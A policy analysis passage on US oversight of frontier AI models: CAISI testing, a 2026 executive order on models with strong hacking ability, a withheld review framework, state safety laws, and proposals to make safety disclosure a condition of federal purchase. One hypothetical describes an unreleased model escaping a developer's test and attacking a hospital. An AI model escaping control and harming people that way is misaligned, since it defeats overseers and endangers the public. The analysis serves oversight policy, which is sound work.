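The Commerce Department already tests some models before anyone can buy them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grew out of the AI Safety Institute. OMB's 2024 rules, since withdrawn, allowed agencies to accept the institute's test results. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but it signed its main testing agreements under the older name.

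On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

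Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. This lets its testers measure what the underlying model can do, whereas an agency testing a chatbot it has bought may see only what gets past the filters. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

The public learns much less. The announcement does not name the unreleased models, give any results or explain who chooses which models CAISI tests. It describes the product improvements that follow as "voluntary", so a developer can presumably release a model even after a bad result. CAISI has published some evaluations, and the one of DeepSeek shows that CAISI can assess a foreign model without a government purchase.

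CAISI also helps develop tests that individual agencies could not easily write. It worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. The models got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so developers cannot train their models on them. An agency without chemists on staff could use scores like these to choose between two chatbots.

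### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
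3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. According to PBS, Trump declined to sign an earlier version in May because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the earlier version gave the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

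The order can apply to a model long before an agency buys it, but the 30-day period depends on a planned release. If a developer keeps a model for its own staff, the period may never begin, though the developer could still invite the government to examine the model. The order also covers only hacking, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model.

In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted how much new machinery it creates for reviewing models.

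### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework that governs these reviews. The White House said the agencies had met the deadline. It briefed invited companies on August 4 and told them it would not publish the text. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

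The administration has barely explained the secrecy. The order classifies the hacking benchmark, which makes sense because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the order does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and early access. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that it asked for the reasons and got no response.

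The official's answer could help someone who requests the framework under FOIA, because the exemption for classified information should not cover an unclassified document. A requester could ask the Treasury Department, one of the departments the order put in charge. Treasury might cite companies' confidential information, but it would have trouble withholding an entire government policy for that reason.

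Some people in industry worry that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the government will have too much power over developers. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations fears that the government will have too little power. Forlini reported that McGuire objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the text.

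Policymakers had expected to see the details too, according to Axios. The order does not require agencies to report to Congress on the framework or on the models they review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objects to the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that research centres working for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. The benchmark could stay classified under this plan.

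### Voluntary commitments and incident reports

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Internal controls could reduce the risks from unreleased models, which contract terms rarely do. But the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

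The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators the companies select.

The White House is also planning a system through which developers would warn the government of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification", but their first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

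Emil Michael, who wrote DoD's memo against Anthropic, will build the reporting system. A developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to someone who could use it in a contract dispute. Giving the reports to a body that does not buy AI would reduce this problem.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

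California's law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. However, the law exempts those summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. The public can read a company's framework without learning which unreleased models it has or how they behave.

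Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

The penalties may be too small to worry the largest companies. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

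The following table compares these channels with procurement records.

| Channel | Coverage | Timing | Legal force | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Models that agencies buy or use | Mostly at or after purchase | Binding, with many exemptions | Award data, civilian inventories and some documents released under FOIA |
| CAISI agreements | Models from five major developers, including unreleased ones | Before and after release | Voluntary | Announcements and some evaluations |
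| Framework under the June order | Models with strong hacking ability, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary | The order, but not the framework or the threshold |
| State laws | Large frontier developers, including some internal use in California | Throughout the year, with deadlines for incidents | Binding | Safety frameworks, but not California's incident reports |

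Only procurement records are designed to show where a model ends up in government. CAISI might know that a model is dangerous, and an inventory might list a chatbot that runs on it, without anyone connecting the two.

### Making safety disclosure a condition of sale

OMB could change its purchasing rules to require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework before agencies buy its models, and to send the federal government a copy of any incident report it files with a state. M-26-04 already ties eligibility and payment to disclosures meant to prevent political bias, so OMB could use the same method for safety. It could also make a CAISI evaluation a condition of sale for the most capable models.

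Contract clauses that require a developer to report incidents would need to cover its whole business. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to a benefits office, and a different, unreleased model escapes from one of the company's tests and attacks a hospital. A clause limited to the chatbot would not require the company to report the attack. Under a broader clause, the office would receive a report and could ask whether the same weakness affected its chatbot.

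Government buyers could also use contracts to ask developers how much of their research their own AI does. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such disclosures would give outsiders information about internal use that they could not get from a product's system card.

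The main advantage of purchasing conditions is speed, because OMB can change its own rules without waiting for Congress. They should also add little work for large developers, because California already requires them to write the frameworks and report incidents. If Congress overrode the state laws, the contract terms could still require some of the same information.

A developer that does not need federal sales could refuse to report, and one that gives its models away might have no contract to lose. Agencies could also lose access to a useful model because its developer filed a report late. Small companies would struggle with paperwork designed for companies as large as OpenAI, although OMB could exempt them by using New York's revenue threshold.

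If a developer expects to lose its contracts whenever it reports a failure, it will look for reasons not to call failures incidents. Agencies should therefore penalize a developer for hiding an incident or failing to fix it, not simply for having one.

Purchasing conditions also depend on what the buyer wants, and DoD has wanted fewer safeguards. A statute would be harder to reverse and could cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

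Congress had three major proposals for such a statute by December 4, 2026, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they could reach inside a company:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
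- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A model that the company never releases might not need that approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

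The SAFE AI Act looks best suited to the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, because evaluators working inside the companies could see a model before they decided whether to sell it. But most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. OMB could require incident reports in new federal contracts well before then.
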